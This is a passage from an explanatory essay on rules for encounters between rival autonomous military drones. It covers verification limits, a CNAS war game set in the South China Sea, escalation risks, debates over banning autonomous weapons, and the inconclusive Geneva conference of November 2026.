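| Where is it, and how is it moving? | Usually, by radar or camera, if it is not hard to detect |
| Does it follow the agreed rules in routine encounters? | Yes, by watching it |
| What do its lights, markings and broadcasts show? | Yes, and other sensors can test whether a broadcast position is true |
| Does it carry weapons? | Sometimes, if they are visible at close range |
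| How many such craft are in the area? | Not reliably, because small ones are easy to hide |
| Who owns it, and is a company running it for a state? | Often not |
| Is it steering itself? | No |
| In what circumstances would it open fire? | No |

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes one situation in which an outsider may be able to detect autonomy. Once a war has begun and both sides are jamming communications, craft that depend on an operator may stop working properly, while autonomous ones keep working. Detection would then be too late to prevent anything, and a state that jammed a drone in peacetime to test whether it was autonomous would be committing the kind of act that the rules are meant to stop.

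A record of compliance gives a rival some reassurance, within limits. If a boat keeps its distance in fifty encounters, its rival can be about 95 per cent confident that it breaks the rule less than 6 per cent of the time in similar conditions. A boat that broke the rule 6 per cent of the time would have only a 4.5 per cent chance of complying fifty times in a row (0.94 to the power of 50). But the boat may have separate crisis rules that its owner has never switched on. The owner can also change its software overnight, so the boat's record can go out of date more suddenly than a crew's reputation for discipline.

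A rival may also provoke a machine to learn how it reacts. CNAS calls this "stimulative intelligence" and notes that it works on remotely piloted craft too, where it reveals the operators' training. An autonomous craft may reveal more. Suppose a drone sounds an alarm when anything comes within a fixed distance, between 0 and 1,000 metres. The rival sends a cheap boat to 500 metres. If the alarm sounds, the fixed distance is more than 500 metres, so the boat tries 750 next time. If not, it tries 250. Each approach halves the possible range, so seven approaches find the distance to within about 8 metres. If the whole fleet runs the same software, the rival can spread those approaches over seven drones and make each look like a minor incident.

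The owner could hide the distance by having each drone choose it at random, but that would make the drones less predictable, and predictability is the main benefit of an encounter agreement. A better compromise is to publish the routine rules, such as how far the drone will keep away and when it will turn, and vary only the reactions that an attacker could exploit. Officers who see a run of close approaches should also consider that the rival may be collecting data, since a forceful reply would give it the data it wants.

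Inspections could answer some questions that watching cannot, but CNAS describes China's record on verification as mixed. Chinese officials tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused them to pry into Soviet society. Western governments usually regard verification as a way to build trust, whereas Beijing tends to want trust first. It also prefers inspections by a group of countries to those by one rival. Rules that each side can check from its own ships are a good place to start because they avoid most of this disagreement.

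### A war game in the South China Sea

CNAS tested its proposals on experts at a workshop in Washington in 2023, just after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. According to Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, the participants included current and former senior American officials, serving and retired high-ranking officers, diplomatic experts, academics, and AI specialists from leading companies. Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 for the project and advised another fund to give the same amount.

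Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who also co-wrote the study of war games about nuclear hacking, ran the exercise. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands. The United States sent ships and aircraft, led by a carrier strike group, to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft in the area, and war seemed close. Each group of participants considered how the crisis might develop if the two countries had already adopted a particular set of rules.

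Drawing on this exercise, Shugart warns that such rules may have little effect in a full-blown crisis. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder on which each rung is more violent than the last. CNAS says one or both sides might set the rules aside because uncrewed craft add a "half-rung" to this ladder, between harassing a rival and killing its people. If B shoots down one of A's drones, A can shoot down one of B's. Both have then shown that they are willing to fight, but nobody has died and both leaders can still stop. Shugart compares this to a pressure-release valve.

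This puts the half-rung in conflict with the rules. An agreement that protects drones from jamming, ramming and gunfire removes the targets that a government might attack to avoid attacking a crewed ship. In a crisis, a government may therefore break the agreement to limit the fighting. CNAS also warns that the other side could treat the violation as a reason for a stronger response, so that the agreement makes matters worse. To reduce this danger, CNAS recommends a clause that lets either government openly suspend the rules. Under its most ambitious proposal, neither could suspend a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft.

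Lin-Greenberg's wargames and the shootdowns of 2015 support the idea that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing people. But destroying a machine works as a lesser step in escalation only if both sides agree on how serious it is. President Trump came within minutes of striking Iran over the loss of one drone in 2019. Autonomous craft could also escalate further on their own if each side's craft retaliate for the last loss before any leader has decided whether the response so far is enough. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) raises the further objection that a state attacking a weaker neighbour with machines faces less opposition at home.

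The participants also concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses or cheats, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. Breaking Defense compares the policy to driving responsibly on a road with reckless drivers, which lowers the risk of accidents but does not eliminate it.

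In the game, Shugart's argument amounts to raising the payoff for complying alone. If A gets 2 instead of 0 when it complies and B cheats, complying gives A an average of 2 + 2r and cheating gives 2 + r, so A never does worse by complying. The higher payoff is plausible for a rule about passing distances, but much less so for a promise to leave drones unarmed in a disputed area, where a side that complied alone might lose the area.

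A single exercise in Washington is weak evidence of what commanders in Beijing would do. Its finding about crises is still believable because it matches the history of prize law and because the people who designed the rules had hoped for a different result.

### Modest measures or binding limits

CNAS recommends rules for encounters partly because it expects attempts to ban autonomous weapons to fail. Some weapons already in service nearly meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies over an area and attacks radars it finds on its own. Compliance with a ban would be hard to check, since a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to become autonomous. Jamming in a major war would also disable drones that cannot act alone, so in the terms of the game, a state that alone complied with a ban would do very badly. Supporters of the weapons add that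 machines may aim more accurately than frightened soldiers and so kill fewer civilians.

Supporters of binding limits argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that nobody may be accountable when a machine chooses the wrong target. They also want to act before the weapons become too common to regulate. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has held that states should ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and should limit the rest by type of target, area and duration. Those limits on the rest would also help contain an incident between rival patrols, although the organisation proposes them mainly to protect civilians and soldiers.

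There is some historical evidence for each camp. In 1995, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had fielded them on any scale. But those lasers offered little that other weapons did not, so a state would have gained little by cheating. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines went ahead without the United States, Russia or China, and more than 160 states joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw, which the treaty allows, so they were not cheating. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban, and they no longer wanted to follow a limit that Russia did not.

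A Foreign Affairs essay excerpted by CNAS (2024) takes a position between the two. It accepts that a complete ban may be unrealistic but calls for practical regulations, and warns that the time to agree on them is running out. Governments can also pursue both rules for encounters and limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first treaty limiting missile defences. The dispute is partly about what to attempt first, and rivals that can adopt a rule this year need not wait for a treaty that may take ten years.

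The American government prefers voluntary principles. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites a Guardian report that it largely wants to let each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. In 2023 the United States introduced a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and officials from more than fifty countries met the following year to discuss how to carry it out. Russia holds that existing law covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper it argued that the UN talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

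China's position may restrict very little, although it sounds stricter. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under the definition in a paper they submitted that year, a weapon counted only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon. In 2022 China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Almost every drone likely to meet an American ship would probably count as acceptable.

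### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States brought these positions to a conference in Geneva that began on November 16, 2026. The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states that includes the ban on blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks on a binding agreement. Fifty states led by Ireland had suggested 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year.

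On the first day of talks on a negotiating mandate, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries were likely to resist. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block a mandate. The talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21 after an all-night session, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That account stresses Russia's objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

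The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument by consensus. States will decide only at the end whether it is binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

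The pessimistic description seems closer. The experts have a deadline, which is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but the same states can block the result in 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. Such a treaty might discourage sales and shape opinion, but it would not bind the American or Russian forces that are most likely to meet a rival's drones.

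Even a strong treaty would leave much of the encounter between A and B unregulated. The proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they would restrict the rule that made B's drone fire, but not the faulty sensor that took it across the line or the jamming it classified as a threat. The two rivals have to agree on rules for those. The United States and China could extend their 2014 memorandum to uncrewed craft while the experts in Geneva are still working, because that needs the consent of two governments instead of 128.
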